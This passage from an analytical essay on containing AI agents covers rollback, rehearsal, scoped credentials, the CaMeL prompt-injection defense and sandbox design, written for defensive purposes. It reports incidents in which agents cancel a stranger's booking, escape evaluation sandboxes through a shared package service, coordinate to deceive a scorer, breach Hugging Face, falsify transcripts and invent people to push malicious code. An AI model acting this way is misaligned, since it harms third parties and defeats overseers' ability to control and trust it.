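Planarian keeps the agent's memory of the failed attempt when it restores the state. It reports which state the agent is now in and what happened last time, so that the agent doesn't repeat the mistake or assume that deleted files still exist. The agent can also create a second copy of its local workspace and try a different plan there.

Working in that second copy is a rehearsal on a shadow copy. The treatment of outside services isn't strictly a rehearsal, because the database really changes and other programs can read the wrong data until someone reverses it. If a rental company's customer records disappear for ten minutes, the compensating action restores the records but not the booking that a clerk turned away. Planarian also forbids a copied workspace from using the proxy unless the outside service can branch its own data, because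 two plans running at once could otherwise interfere.

The measured delays are small. Saving the state after every tool call added about 1% to the time for nine system-administration tasks and less than 3% for 16 software configuration tasks. Conventional full snapshots added 20% and 59%, respectively. On 50 database tasks that included a rollback of both the workspace and the database, Planarian added 3%. Much of this state-saving happens while the agent waits for the language model's next reply, so it hardly delays the task.

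These figures measure speed, and the study didn't count how many harmful actions anyone caught in time. The researchers have built the compensating actions only for SQL, the standard database query language. They also assume that nobody else is changing the same data. If a colleague edits a record after the agent does, restoring the agent's saved copy could erase the colleague's edit too.

Even so, refusing irreversible requests would have helped at PocketOS if such a proxy had been the agent's only route to Railway. Railway's interface offered no way to reverse a deletion at the time, so the proxy would have refused the call. Now that Railway keeps deleted volumes for 48 hours, a proxy could allow the call and restore the volume if someone objected. Railway's change works for every customer and every tool, without customers having to install anything. If a provider is willing to delay the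 commit in this way, that is probably better than asking each deployer to build an undo operation.

### What to check, and which plans are worth it

A person or a program still has to judge the effects that a rehearsal lists. If a person reviews every list, they may start approving out of habit again. Rules about effects are often easier to write than rules about commands. The agent that maintains a customer database might normally change fewer than ten records per task, so the harness could commit small changes automatically and hold any plan that changes more than 100. That rule would catch a mass deletion no matter which script caused it. It wouldn't catch a plan that puts the wrong address in a single record, because the number of changes would be normal.

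The earlier arithmetic helps decide where a rehearsal is worthwhile. With p again the chance of a harmful failure, let D be the damage, s the share of failures that the rehearsal reveals and the check then stops, and c the cost of rehearsing one plan. The rehearsal pays when

p × s × D > c

Suppose a rehearsal costs $5, mostly for somebody's time, and stops half of all failures. When a failure could do $10 million of damage to the customer database, rehearsal saves money if the agent fails more than once in a million tasks. For a file with a backup, where a mistake costs $50, the agent would have to fail in more than one task out of five for rehearsal to save money.

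But once the $2 limit from the earlier example cuts the possible loss to $10,000, rehearsal is worth its cost only if the agent fails more than once in 1,000 tasks. Fixed limits therefore remove much of the need for rehearsal in routine work, at least when the limits hold.

The balance changes when a task requires wide access, as Grigorev's did. If the company moves its customer records to a new system, the agent needs permission to change every record, so the company must lift the limit and put the full $10 million at risk again. A company might do this only a few times a year, so it is practical to make a complete copy each time, run the whole plan on it, and have someone who knows the data read the result.

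## The argument that isolation misses agents with legitimate outside access

An assistant that books, pays, sends email or edits shared records works mostly in systems that belong to other people, and it needs a valid login to use them. A sandbox protects the machine the agent runs on. Its allowlist must include a booking service for the agent to book anything, but the sandbox doesn't control which bookings the agent cancels there. Rehearsal is also limited, because a company can copy its own database before moving customer records, but it can't copy its bank, an airline or a gym.

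CoSAI therefore distinguishes reach (whether an agent can get to a resource) from authority (what it may do there). The coalition considers limits on authority as important as containment, and its main example is a gym class in Melbourne.

### The gym booking

In April 2026 Andrew Bird, who works in the AI industry, asked his AI agent to book him into a popular pilates class. ABC News in Australia reported the case on August 10, and other outlets have mostly retold its report. According to *AI agent hacks gym to secure pilates class spot*, a BBC article republished by SigmaLive, the agent was OpenClaw running Claude Opus 4.6. Bird gave it instructions through WhatsApp and had already used it for email, his calendar and restaurant bookings.

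The agent reported that it had booked Bird into classes months ahead, which the gym's rules didn't allow. Bird was fourth on the waiting list for another class and asked whether the agent could move him up. It cancelled the reservation of the person who was first on the list. "I tested this with the person in waitlist position #1," it told him, adding that he had moved from fourth to third. Bird asked it to reverse the cancellation, but it couldn't. IBTimes UK's *AI Assistant Hacked Gym Booking System, Deleted Stranger's Reservation* reports that the agent apologized, said the member would have to rejoin at the back, and admitted that it should have tested the move before making it for real. Bird then had it write a warning to the company that supplies the booking software.

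Bird had asked a question, and the agent answered it by trying. The agent called this a test but ran it on the real waiting list, so the changes took effect. Engadget's *An OpenClaw agent reportedly hacked a gym's booking system* suggests that better instructions from Bird probably wouldn't have prevented this, since hardly anyone would think to tell the agent not to remove other people from the list.

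The booking service was at fault too. Its website enforced the limit on advance bookings, but the underlying software didn't. The software also didn't check whether the person cancelling a reservation had made it. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 4.6 Found a Gym API Flaw* (2026) identifies the missing check as the top risk on a 2023 list by OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes security guidance. Any member with some technical skill could presumably have done what the agent did. NDTV's *AI Assistant Hacks Gym Booking System, Books Slot And Removes User* reports that the supplier told ABC News it didn't discuss specific security matters.

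There are reasons to be careful with Bird's story. Information Age, the Australian Computer Society's magazine, reported that many readers doubted his account and pointed out that his company sells AI products. He has also deleted his original blog post without explaining why.

A reconstruction makes the account more plausible. The security firm Aikido built an imitation booking system with both flaws and connected it to an April 2026 version of OpenClaw running the same model. In nine of ten runs the agent got around the limit on advance bookings, five times after the user's first message. In two runs it cancelled another invented member's reservation, although nobody had told it to exploit a flaw. With so few runs, the true rate of such cancellations could be anywhere from about 3% to 56%. Aikido left the model's extended reasoning off and expects that more reasoning would have produced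 more refusals.

CoSAI argues that no isolation boundary would have stopped the cancellation, because the agent never escaped anything. That is nearly right. An allowlist that excluded the gym's service would have stopped the cancellation, but it would also have blocked the booking. The Australian Signals Directorate, the government's cybersecurity agency, responded the day after the ABC report by advising people to keep agents to low-risk tasks and review what the agents do (ASD, 2026), but most people would have considered booking a pilates class low-risk.

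### Two credentials for one booking

People who hold this view would tie everything an agent does to a specific person, action, resource and condition. CoSAI wants the agent's credential to carry these limits and software outside the agent to check them on every call. The credential would then specify which part of the service the agent may call, and also whose reservation it may change and up to what limit.

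Suppose Bird could choose between two credentials for his assistant. The first is valid for the gym's booking service and has no other limits. The second has four:

- **Person:** the assistant, acting for Bird
- **Action:** book or cancel
- **Resource:** reservations in Bird's name
- **Condition:** classes in the next seven days, with his approval for cancellations

| What the assistant requests | Credential limited to the service | Credential limited to Bird's reservations |
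|---|---|---|
| Book Bird into a class this week | Allowed | Allowed |
| Book Bird into a class in three months | Allowed | Refused, because of the condition |
| Cancel Bird's own reservation | Allowed | Allowed if he approves |
| Cancel the reservation of the person ahead of him | Allowed | Refused, because it isn't his |

For the last request, the service looks up who owns the reservation, finds another member's name and refuses. The agent's reason for asking doesn't matter, so the check works equally well whether the agent is overzealous, mistaken or acting on a prompt injection. The refusal leaves Bird in fourth place, since he wasn't entitled to do anything that would have moved him up.

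This kind of check would help with some of the cases that auto mode's classifier missed. A credential limited to the user's own jobs would have stopped the agent that tried to cancel a colleague's computing job, because the cluster records who owns each job. But it would not have stopped the agent from cancelling the wrong one of the user's own jobs.

### Passing authority to another agent

An agent may hand part of its task to a sub-agent, which is another agent that it starts and directs. CoSAI points out that a sub-agent can run in a perfect sandbox and still inherit all of its parent's permissions. It proposes giving each sub-agent its own identity and only the permissions its task needs, which must never be broader than the parent's in resources, actions or conditions. If Bird's assistant starts a sub-agent to look up class times, it needs to read the timetable but shouldn't be able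 to cancel anything.

The rule that no sub-agent may have more authority than its parent is not enough when the authority is an amount. If a parent may spend $100 and gives each of five sub-agents a $100 limit, no sub-agent's limit exceeds the parent's, but together they can spend $500. The parent has to divide its budget, or all of them have to draw on one shared limit.

In January 2026, an attacker hid an instruction in a bug report that led, with the help of further flaws, to a malicious package in an official update of Cline, a coding assistant. Krebs on Security (2026) quotes a blog that compares this to a "confused deputy", a program tricked into misusing authority it holds for somebody else. Developers had authorized Cline to act for them, and the compromised version passed that authority to a second agent they had never approved. A rule against widening authority wouldn't have helped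 if the second agent received only the authority Cline already had, and the transfer probably didn't go through any software that could have applied the rule.

### Caps, confirmations and refunds

A cap limits the damage from actions the agent is allowed to take. A limit of $100 per purchase does little by itself, because an agent that makes 50 purchases can still spend $5,000. A weekly limit of $300 keeps the loss to at most $300 a week until someone notices the problem. Caps on the number of emails, deletions or changed records work the same way. Caps wouldn't have helped the gym member, because the agent cancelled only one reservation.

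A confirmation request that described the effect could have helped. "Cancel another member's place" would probably have alarmed Bird, whereas a function name and a reservation number might not have. Confirmation would also make responsibility clearer. IBTimes UK notes that the relevant Australian computer offences require proof that a person knew the access or change was unauthorized, and Bird says he never intended the cancellation. An assistant should ask for confirmation only before acts it can't reverse, so that people keep reading the requests. Somebody has to list those acts for each service in advance. Bird's agent found out that it couldn't restore the reservation only after cancelling it.

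Outside services can also offer test accounts with invented customers, where no money moves. Trying the cancellation on an invented waiting list would have harmed nobody. But the test would have shown that the cancellation worked, which could have encouraged the agent to repeat it on the real list. Someone would still have needed to decide that the cancellation was wrong.

An act that has already taken effect can only be offset by a compensating action, such as a refund, a correction or a new booking, and other people may have acted in between. Suppose an agent wrongly cancels a $400 flight and the airline refunds the full price. If the seat is gone and the next one costs $650, the traveler is still $250 worse off. At the gym, even a working function for adding people back would have put the member behind everyone already waiting, including Bird, unless the service could restore the old order.

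Compensating actions also require authority. If a shop's agent may issue refunds to correct its mistakes, it can also issue refunds that aren't due. Refunds therefore need caps too, and the deployer has to include them in the blast radius.

### Tracking where data came from

These limits apply to the agent's actions, but a permitted action can still use data that an attacker supplied. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) presents CaMeL, a Google DeepMind design that addresses this problem. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, welcomed it as an exception to two and a half years of "alarmingly little progress" on the problem.

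CaMeL divides the agent's work between two models, a planner and a reader. The planner reads the user's request and writes a short program in restricted Python, without seeing any emails, files or web pages. The reader extracts information from such material but has no tools. An interpreter runs the program, makes the tool calls, and tags every value with its source and permitted uses. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), the interpreter checks these tags against a policy at each tool call.

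Suppose a user asks the assistant to tell her friend Ben when her next class is. The planner writes three steps:

1. Find the latest email from the gym.
2. Have the reader extract the class time.
3. Send the time to Ben.

If the email contains a prompt injection meant to obtain the user's bank details, the reader may follow it. But the program has no step that fetches bank details, and the reader can't add one. The reader can at most return a wrong or misleading value in place of the time.

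The tags matter when the attacker can cause harm by changing a value. If the user had asked the assistant to reply to whatever address the email gave, that address would come from untrusted text. A policy could forbid sending private information to such an address. The interpreter would then block the message or, as TechSpot describes, ask the user to confirm it.

CaMeL by itself wouldn't have protected the gym member, because there was no prompt injection. Bird's own request could have led the planner to include the cancellation. The interpreter is a convenient place to check who owns a reservation, but somebody would have to write that rule and give the interpreter the right data.

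### Few successful attacks, but many unfinished tasks

The usual test for such systems is AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents do office, banking and travel tasks while attackers plant prompt injections in the data. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) ran CaMeL on AgentDojo's banking tasks using two models, with and without the policy checks, and compared it with their own agent, Randori. *SecureClaw* (2026) ran an adapted version of CaMeL on all of the benchmark's tasks.

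| Test | System | Ordinary tasks completed | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Garby and colleagues, banking | CaMeL without policy checks | 67% to 71% | 5 of 622 |
| Garby and colleagues, banking | CaMeL with policy checks | 37.5% | 0 of 588 |
| Garby and colleagues, banking | Randori | 65% to 75% | 2 of 1,296 |
| *SecureClaw*, full benchmark | CaMeL | 30% | 0 of 629 |

The CaMeL attack figures from Garby and colleagues include only runs that finished. The banking set also has just 16 ordinary tasks, each run three times, so the completion rates are rough. Still, separating the two models seems to have provided most of the protection. The policy checks eliminated the last five successful attacks but reduced the number of completed tasks by almost half. That could be a reasonable trade-off for an assistant that moves money, since an attack success rate of 0.8% per attempt is high if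 an attacker can keep trying.

The attack figures also make defense look harder than it was. In 97 of the 144 combinations of task and attack, the attacker needed a tool call or file read that the user's task would not normally involve. A plan written before the agent reads any outside text will usually defeat these attacks without tracking any data.

*AutoDojo* (2026) is a harder test because it rewrites its injections until they get past whichever defense it faces. CaMeL was one of the two most robust systems, both of which restrict where a tool's inputs may come from instead of trying to recognize malicious text. This favors CaMeL over filters and classifiers that look for suspicious wording, which the paper argues are at a disadvantage because the attacker always moves last.

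Several later papers propose ways to recover the lost work. SecureClaw, a system from one of these papers, completed 59 of the 97 ordinary tasks, compared with CaMeL's 29, but let a few attacks through. Its developers had to adapt CaMeL to their test, so some of CaMeL's failures may come from the adaptation.

Randori first tests its program on an artificial version of the task, where every tool result is safe, and runs it on real data only once it works. Its planner can also approve particular uses of untrusted data in advance, such as using a file's contents to pay a bill. Without these approvals, the completion rate fell from 75% to 62.5% with one model and from 65% to 54% with another.

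Both of Randori's failures involved the same pairing of task and attack. The user told the agent to read a file and follow its payment instructions, and an attacker had replaced the file's contents. Garby and colleagues report that an attack of this kind also succeeded in CaMeL's original evaluation, where its designers considered it out of scope. The agent did exactly what the user had asked, so tracking the data can't distinguish the attack from the task. A cap on payments or a confirmation that shows the recipient would be more useful here.

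Garby and colleagues also dispute how reliable CaMeL's tracking is. They found cases where a secret, such as an account balance, could influence a message without the message inheriting the secret's tag. The tracking doesn't cover the loop that lets CaMeL retry a failed program, so repeated attempts could gradually reveal a secret. A retry during a live run may also repeat side effects, which would be serious if one were a payment. Their own system has machine-checked proofs about how its tags spread, but the proofs assume that its developers labeled the data sources correctly.

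CaMeL has practical drawbacks too. *ToolFence* (2026) found it significantly slower than defenses that filter text or adjust prompts. The planner also needs the format of each tool's results in advance. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends the design to several cooperating agents, had to add these formats to every tool description, though it calls this a modest, one-time job for developers. Planning in advance is harder for an agent that operates a computer screen. The version in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) has to write a single plan with branches for what might appear on screens it hasn't seen.

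CaMeL may not be the only cause of the low completion rates. Garby and colleagues cite a similar system, TypeGuard, which completed 15 of 21 workplace-chat tasks with its policies off and 8 with them on. Its developers concluded that many of the tasks required data to move in ways that no secure policy would allow. If so, a deployer has to redesign such tasks, ask a person or accept the risk.

### Why authority limits still need a sandbox

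The main difficulty with bounded authority is that the outside service has to support it. Bird couldn't have obtained the second credential, because a service that never checks who owns a reservation can't limit a credential to one person's reservations. CoSAI's rule for delegated authority is to refuse access when a service can't enforce the narrower limits. That rule would have kept the assistant out of the gym's system altogether.

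Bird could have put a credential proxy between the agent and the service. The proxy would hold his gym login, record each reservation it made for him, and block cancellation of any others. Somebody would have to build this for every service and update it whenever the service changed, which is practical for a company with a few important suppliers but hardly practical for someone booking a pilates class. The proxy also works only if the agent has no other way to use Bird's login. Closing off other routes requires limits on the agent's file and network access, which a sandbox provides.

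Authority limits don't contain code that the agent runs locally, either. A coding assistant with a credential that can only read one table may still run a test script that deletes the user's documents, because the script needs no credential. The assistant may also find a more powerful credential, as the PocketOS agent did. Giving that agent a narrower credential for its assigned task would have made no difference while it could still read the more powerful one.

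## Whether sandboxes hold against capable models

Limits on an agent's authority work only if the agent can't get around them, and engineers have known for half a century how hard that is to guarantee. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973), the computer scientist Butler Lampson considered a customer who runs somebody else's program on private data. The customer wants the answer but doesn't want the program to pass the data to the program's owner. Lampson called preventing this the confinement problem.

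A confined program can leak data even when it is cut off from files and messages. If the owner charges for the program's use, the program has to send a bill, which the customer permits, and it could hide some of the customer's data there. Lampson also pointed out that confinement has to extend to any untrusted program that the confined one calls. The simplest solution is to forbid the confined program from calling any other program, but he considered this impractical.

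### Why a working agent needs an opening

An agent that fixes a login bug may need a software library, so its sandbox has to let a request out and a library in. The agent's choice of library can carry information out of the sandbox. If it can choose among 1,000 libraries, each request can carry up to about ten bits, because ten yes-or-no answers distinguish 1,024 possibilities. The deployer can narrow this channel by limiting the number of requests. Closing it completely would require removing the agent's choice, and the agent might then not get the library it needs.

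A deployer who knows in advance which libraries a task requires can install them in the sandbox and disconnect it from the network. But the agent still has to hand back its work, and somebody will use that work elsewhere. The build script in the earlier example did its damage when the programmer ran it outside the sandbox.

Most companies could tolerate a channel that leaks a few bits at a time. Flaws in the program at the other end are a greater risk to them, because an agent that takes control of that program can access whatever the program can.

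### How agents got from OpenAI to Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their sandboxes and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI published a technical report on the incident on August 26. The agents were taking ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI had switched off the classifiers that normally block hacking to measure the models' full ability. An experimental model did most of the damage. OpenAI had trained it to be persistent and never intended to release it.

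Each agent had its own container with no direct internet connection. It installed software through Artifactory, a package service on OpenAI's research network that fetched libraries from the internet. Some workloads could also reach the web through a controlled cache, but the package service became the main way out of the sandbox.

Many sandboxes used the service with the same login, and agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate found that they could leave messages there for one another. At first they needed only the access that OpenAI had given them for installing software. Agents also exploited previously unknown flaws in the service to reach the internet. OpenAI had confined the agents much more tightly than the service they called, which is the mistake Lampson's rule was meant to prevent.

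METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the scale of what followed. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, carried out the inquiry with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents in these evaluations. More than 50 of them joined the message board within a few hours of its first message on July 8. By July 13, about 1,200 had joined and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

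Many of these agents had a task they couldn't complete. No model had ever solved 198 of the evaluation's 898 tasks, and some of those were probably impossible because of mistakes in the evaluation. These 198 tasks, 22% of the total, made up 93% of those discussed on the board. OpenAI describes the agents as looking for solutions online, but METR concluded that they mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could deceive it. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the required answers, but they held back because they expected the scorer to check how they had obtained them. They attacked another company to get around this check, which OpenAI had never implemented, as far as METR could establish.

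Between July 11 and July 13, the agents ran their own code on 41 of the production workers that process datasets for Hugging Face. They went from one worker to administrator-level access to part of the company's computing infrastructure in less than 13 hours. They also took production credentials and downloaded four private code repositories. Agents also compromised OpenAI's research infrastructure, although OpenAI reports no effect on its products or its customers' data.

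### Warnings that didn't stop the tests

OpenAI had several chances to prevent the attack on Hugging Face. By its own account, agents first reached the internet through the package service on May 26, 46 days before the attack began.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI noticed | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using a message board, and forbidden internet access | The report mentions no action to stop it |
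| June 27 | A monitoring tool detected unusual traffic, which responders traced to agents using the package service | On-call staff advised that the evaluation could continue |
| July 5 | The package service had crashed, and responders found that somebody had taken administrator-level control of it | OpenAI rebuilt the service, removed the shared login and resumed cybersecurity tests on July 7 |
| July 19 | A monitoring tool detected unusual activity on OpenAI's own systems | OpenAI stopped the evaluation and connected it to Hugging Face the next day |

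After the rebuild, agents reached the internet again on July 8. OpenAI didn't begin the response that stopped them until 11 days later. In the meantime, Hugging Face discovered the intrusion and announced it on July 16. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but as a customer asking whether its own data was safe.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. The June alert is the most troubling. The monitoring worked, and the responders correctly identified the evaluation, the message board and the service that the agents were misusing, but the people on call decided this was no reason to stop. Even after the crash in July, the leaders responsible for incident response didn't know how significant the message board was.

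OpenAI now monitors its models' written reasoning as well as their actions during training and evaluation. It says its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. But OpenAI improved its detection after studying what these agents had done, so that claim benefits from hindsight. An earlier alert also wouldn't have helped if the person who received it had made the same decision as on June 27.

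Under a new rule, OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity if they receive a severe alert and can't show within 30 minutes that it is false. The company is also building a way to end an evaluation automatically if nobody responds. These changes would make stopping the default when the evidence is unclear. They will also interrupt some legitimate research, so OpenAI will have to keep false alarms rare if it wants staff to follow the rule.

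Monitoring also depends on accurate records. METR found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, so that the transcript showed a different command from the one the agent ran. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately receive. The two statements are hard to reconcile without knowing which records each organization examined. Either way, a company should record an agent's actions with software that the agent can't alter.

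The chronology of the warnings comes almost entirely from OpenAI. Three outside researchers spent six days on its premises and mostly examined records from July 7 to July 13. Their review did not cover the company's earlier training incidents or its own investigation, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. In Harvard Gazette's *When AI goes rogue* (2026), the computer scientist James Mickens calls the explanations from OpenAI and Anthropic plausible, but says the public lacks the detail to verify them fully.

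### When the agents already had the internet

In a second case from the same month, described in AISI's *Incident Report*, seven models attempted cybersecurity challenges on simulated networks. In 10 of the 122 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organizations.

In the most serious sequence, an agent running Claude Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a public software project. It invented several people to press the project's maintainer to accept the code. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm.

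The agents didn't have to escape to do any of this. AISI ran them in virtual machines that separated them from its other systems, and gave them internet access so that they could download tools. It had also switched off the models' cybersecurity classifiers. According to AISI, no agent tried to break out of its virtual machine, so the incident provides almost no evidence about whether the machine would have held. Press accounts, such as Scientific American's, also made this clear.

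AISI's mistake was in what it permitted. It says it had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier models and didn't revisit that decision quickly enough as models improved. The mistake resembles the one in the gym-booking case, where an agent could reach a service and nothing adequately limited what it did there. Better isolation of the virtual machine wouldn't have protected the maintainer, but an allowlist for the tools the task required probably would have helped.

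Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in 9 of its 43 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in 1 of its 35 runs. The remaining five models took none in 44 runs combined. The figure of 9 in 43 isn't a reliable rate for Mythos 5, because the runs influenced one another. One agent left public messages, accounts and files that later agents found and used, and most of the 19 actions were part of a single line of activity. In some runs, a faulty prompt had also led the agent to conclude that it couldn't solve the challenge within the rules.

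OpenAI had early warnings and let its agents continue, whereas AISI's monitoring caught the unsanctioned activity late. The activity began on July 25, and general security monitoring detected it on July 28 from suspicious traffic. Nobody had built monitoring for the evaluation itself. Once staff understood what was happening, they stopped every run within about an hour.

AISI now plans to limit internet access more precisely and to watch evaluations as they run. It also concludes that "good containment should not depend on the model choosing not to test its boundaries." Its virtual machines may have met that standard, but these runs don't show whether they did.

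### Poor construction or an inherent limit

The chief executive of Coder, which sells environments for running agents, argues in TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring* that people have drawn the wrong lesson from the Hugging Face incident. He says many sandboxes are built so badly that they are easy to escape, and that a properly configured one would have led to a very different result. His company benefits if customers believe this, but OpenAI's report supports him on several points, such as that many workloads shared one login and that the package service gave agents a route around the network controls. Green (2026) adds in *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?* that OpenAI rebuilt the service without fixing a flaw in its operating system that had been publicly known for weeks.

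Coder's chief executive makes "properly configured" more precise using the Agent Sandbox Taxonomy, a draft standard from March 2026. It divides a sandbox into seven layers, including files, network, credentials and monitoring, and scores the strength of each from 0 to 4. A layer scores 0 if nothing enforces its limits, 1 if the program inside can ignore them, and 2 if software enforces limits that the program can't bypass from inside but an operator could change. It scores 3 if the kernel enforces the limits irreversibly, and 4 if the protected resource doesn't exist inside the sandbox. He gives OpenAI's network boundary a 2, based on what the company had disclosed.

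This is a useful way to compare products, but it also shows a limit to what good construction can achieve. A 4 for the network means the sandbox has no connection, so an agent that has to download libraries or call a booking service while it works can't use such a sandbox. The best it can get is a strong boundary with an opening, and somebody has to secure whatever is on the other side.

OpenAI's experience shows how difficult that is. The rebuilt package service came online early on July 6, and within two days agents had again reached the internet through it. They used another previously unknown flaw, so correct settings alone might not have stopped them. On July 9, an agent took control of the virtual machine around its sandbox and tried to connect to the internet. OpenAI's network controls correctly blocked the attempt, but the agent then went through the package service, which the controls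 allowed it to use.

A virtual machine may also be less secure than its reputation suggests. In *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent*, Schneier (2026) reports a finding by the security firm Trail of Bits that an off-the-shelf virtual machine can't contain a modern agent with strong hacking skills. Even harmless-looking features, such as a display, give the agent more to attack. By contrast, researchers at Oxford and AISI who tested container sandboxes found that models could exploit well-known weaknesses but failed at the hardest escapes (Help Net Security, *Breaking out*, 2026).

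Coder's chief executive could reasonably reply that a virtual machine with an unnecessary display isn't properly built, since removing unused features is ordinary good practice. But if people decide that a sandbox was badly built only after an agent escapes from it, no escape could ever count as evidence that well-built sandboxes fail. People who think well-built sandboxes can contain agents need to say in advance which designs they expect to hold.

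In a passage that Willison quotes, Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, observes that agents in separate sandboxes left instructions for each other in a shared package service, and that the instructions changed what the recipients did. He asks readers to imagine the same thing happening among people's personal AI assistants through email, Slack or shared documents. An instruction that takes over one assistant and makes it pass the instruction on could then spread from user to user, like a computer worm. Green cites evidence from OpenAI that models will pass on such instructions, but says that nobody has yet seen such a worm in the wild.

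Even an excellent sandbox around each assistant in his example would not stop the instruction from spreading, because it arrives in an email the assistant is supposed to read and leaves in one it is allowed to send. An evaluation laboratory can give each sandbox its own copy of a package service, which would remove the shared channel but take more storage and maintenance. Nobody can do the same for email, because people use it to reach one another. Limits on authority, such as a cap on messages or confirmation before the assistant writes to a new address, would slow the spread but make the assistant less useful.

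### How communication weakens several layers

Communication between agents also matters to people who only want to build a stronger sandbox. Security engineers usually put several independent layers of protection around anything dangerous, because an attacker then has to defeat all of them. OpenAI recommends this in its report and has since put two separate layers of network controls around its riskiest tests.

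Suppose, using invented figures, that a sandbox has two layers and one agent in 1,000 can get through each. If the layers are independent and the agents work alone, one in a million will get through both. The chance that at least one of 10,000 agents escapes is then about 1%.

Suppose the agents can exchange messages, and any that gets through the first layer can show the others how. About ten of the 10,000 will get through that layer unaided. All 10,000 can then attack the second layer, where about ten will succeed. An escape that had a 1% chance is now almost certain, although neither layer has become weaker.

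Real agents won't all share what they find, and a method that works in one sandbox may not work in another. But METR reports that the agents at OpenAI together reached milestones they couldn't have reached alone, partly because some of them risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the rest. They did this even though at most 6% of them (1,200 out of at least 20,000) joined the message board. A deployer who runs many agents should therefore treat contact between their sandboxes as a breach, even if no agent has reached the internet. OpenAI's responders knew about such contact on June 27 and let the evaluation continue.

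### What the failures can establish

OpenAI's configuration failed to contain its models, which shows that a container, a blocked internet connection and a monitoring tool are not always enough. The failure is also good evidence that a shared service needs as much protection as the sandboxes that use it.

The OpenAI case doesn't show how often a well-built sandbox would fail. Sandboxes that hold rarely make the news, so we know about some failures but not how many sandboxes faced a similar challenge. The models at OpenAI were also working without their usual safeguards, on tasks that some of them couldn't complete, and one had been trained to keep going. Anthropic's three evaluation incidents don't help us estimate the failure rate either, because those test environments were connected to the internet by mistake.

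At least one commercial sandbox, however, apparently contained an agent that controlled the application inside it. During the attack, the agent took over an application that a customer was running on Modal, a cloud computing service, but Modal says that its platform and its isolation between customers weren't compromised. This is weak evidence, because the agent could already use the application to connect to the internet and may not have tried to go further.

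Safeguards that these models lacked probably make such an incident much less likely in ordinary use, but they may not prevent it. OpenAI found in preliminary experiments that its production harness and instructions could reduce a model's tendency to attack infrastructure outside its task more than a hundredfold. If a hundredfold cut had applied to the 1,200 agents on the message board, about 12 would have remained, and it took only one to start the board.

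### A test that could settle the dispute

To find out whether poor construction explains these failures, supporters of each view would first have to agree on what counts as a well-built sandbox. They would then publish the design before anyone attacked it and have independent engineers confirm that the sandbox matched it. Companies may resist, since a published design also helps attackers. But nobody can test whether a sandbox is well built without knowing how it was built, and Coder's chief executive couldn't score most layers of OpenAI's sandbox from what the company had disclosed.

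The testers would then directly instruct capable models to escape, with the models' safeguards off and ample time and computing power. An agent would succeed by retrieving a harmless file from outside the sandbox. The experiment would run on machines connected to nothing else, since the testers couldn't assume that the sandboxes would hold. They would include an ordinary sandbox for comparison, because if no agent could escape even from that one, the test would be too easy on the sandboxes to be informative.

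The well-built sandbox would need at least three versions: one with no network, one with its own copy of a package service, and one that shares a single service with many other sandboxes.

| Result | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Agents escape only from the ordinary sandbox | Poor construction caused the failures |
| Agents also escape from well-built sandboxes that share a service | Contact through shared services defeats good construction |
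| Agents escape from well-built sandboxes that each have their own service | Any network opening is too dangerous for these models |
| Agents escape even without a network | Present designs can't contain these models |

The testers should count attempts by group rather than by agent, because agents that share information don't fail independently. If 300 groups tried and none escaped, the testers could be 95% confident, by the rule of three, that a group's chance of escaping was below 1%. That risk might be acceptable for an agent that edits documents, but not for thousands of agents with hacking skills. The testers would also have to repeat the test for each major new model, since a sandbox that held against the last one may not hold against the next.

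None of these versions would test Green's worry about personal assistants, which use channels that their owners want them to have. To test that, researchers could connect several hundred assistants through an imitation email service, plant one harmful instruction and count how many assistants pass it on. They could then repeat the experiment with caps and confirmations to see which limits stop the spread.

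Finally, a company should test its staff along with its sandbox. It could stage a harmless escape without warning the people on call, then measure how long they take to notice it and how long they then take to stop the agents. At OpenAI, stopping the agents took longer than noticing the escape, so a company that improved only its detection might find the next escape sooner and still let it continue.

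## Whether a rehearsal predicts the real run

People who rehearse an agent's plans infer that a plan that did no harm in rehearsal will do none in the real run. If a plan has a small chance p of causing harm and rehearsals stop a share s of the harmful plans, a clean rehearsal lowers that chance to about p × (1 − s). If one plan in 1,000 is harmful and rehearsals catch half of the harmful ones, about one in 2,000 of the plans that pass will still do harm. If rehearsals catch 95%, about one in 20,000 will.

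The value of a clean rehearsal depends on how closely it matches the real run. The two can differ because the real system's state changes before the plan runs, because outsiders respond in ways no rehearsal could reproduce, because the sandbox lacks something the real system has, or because the agent itself behaves differently.

### Forty records become 4,000

Suppose an agent has to delete customer accounts marked inactive. At two o'clock it rehearses the deletion on a copy of the database, and 40 accounts disappear. A manager reads the list and approves it at half past two. Meanwhile, a colleague has imported 3,960 old accounts, marked inactive until somebody could review them. The agent runs the same command on the real database and deletes 4,000 accounts.

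The command's text never changed, so rereading it would have revealed nothing. The manager approved 40 deletions, but the harness treated her approval as permission to run a command. It could have tied the approval to what the rehearsal found:

1. The rehearsal records the identifier and version number of each of the 40 accounts.
2. The manager approves that list.
3. When the agent is ready to commit, the database checks that the command still matches those 40 accounts and no others, and that none of them has changed.
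4. If the check passes, the database deletes the listed accounts in the same transaction. Otherwise it deletes nothing, and the agent has to rehearse again.

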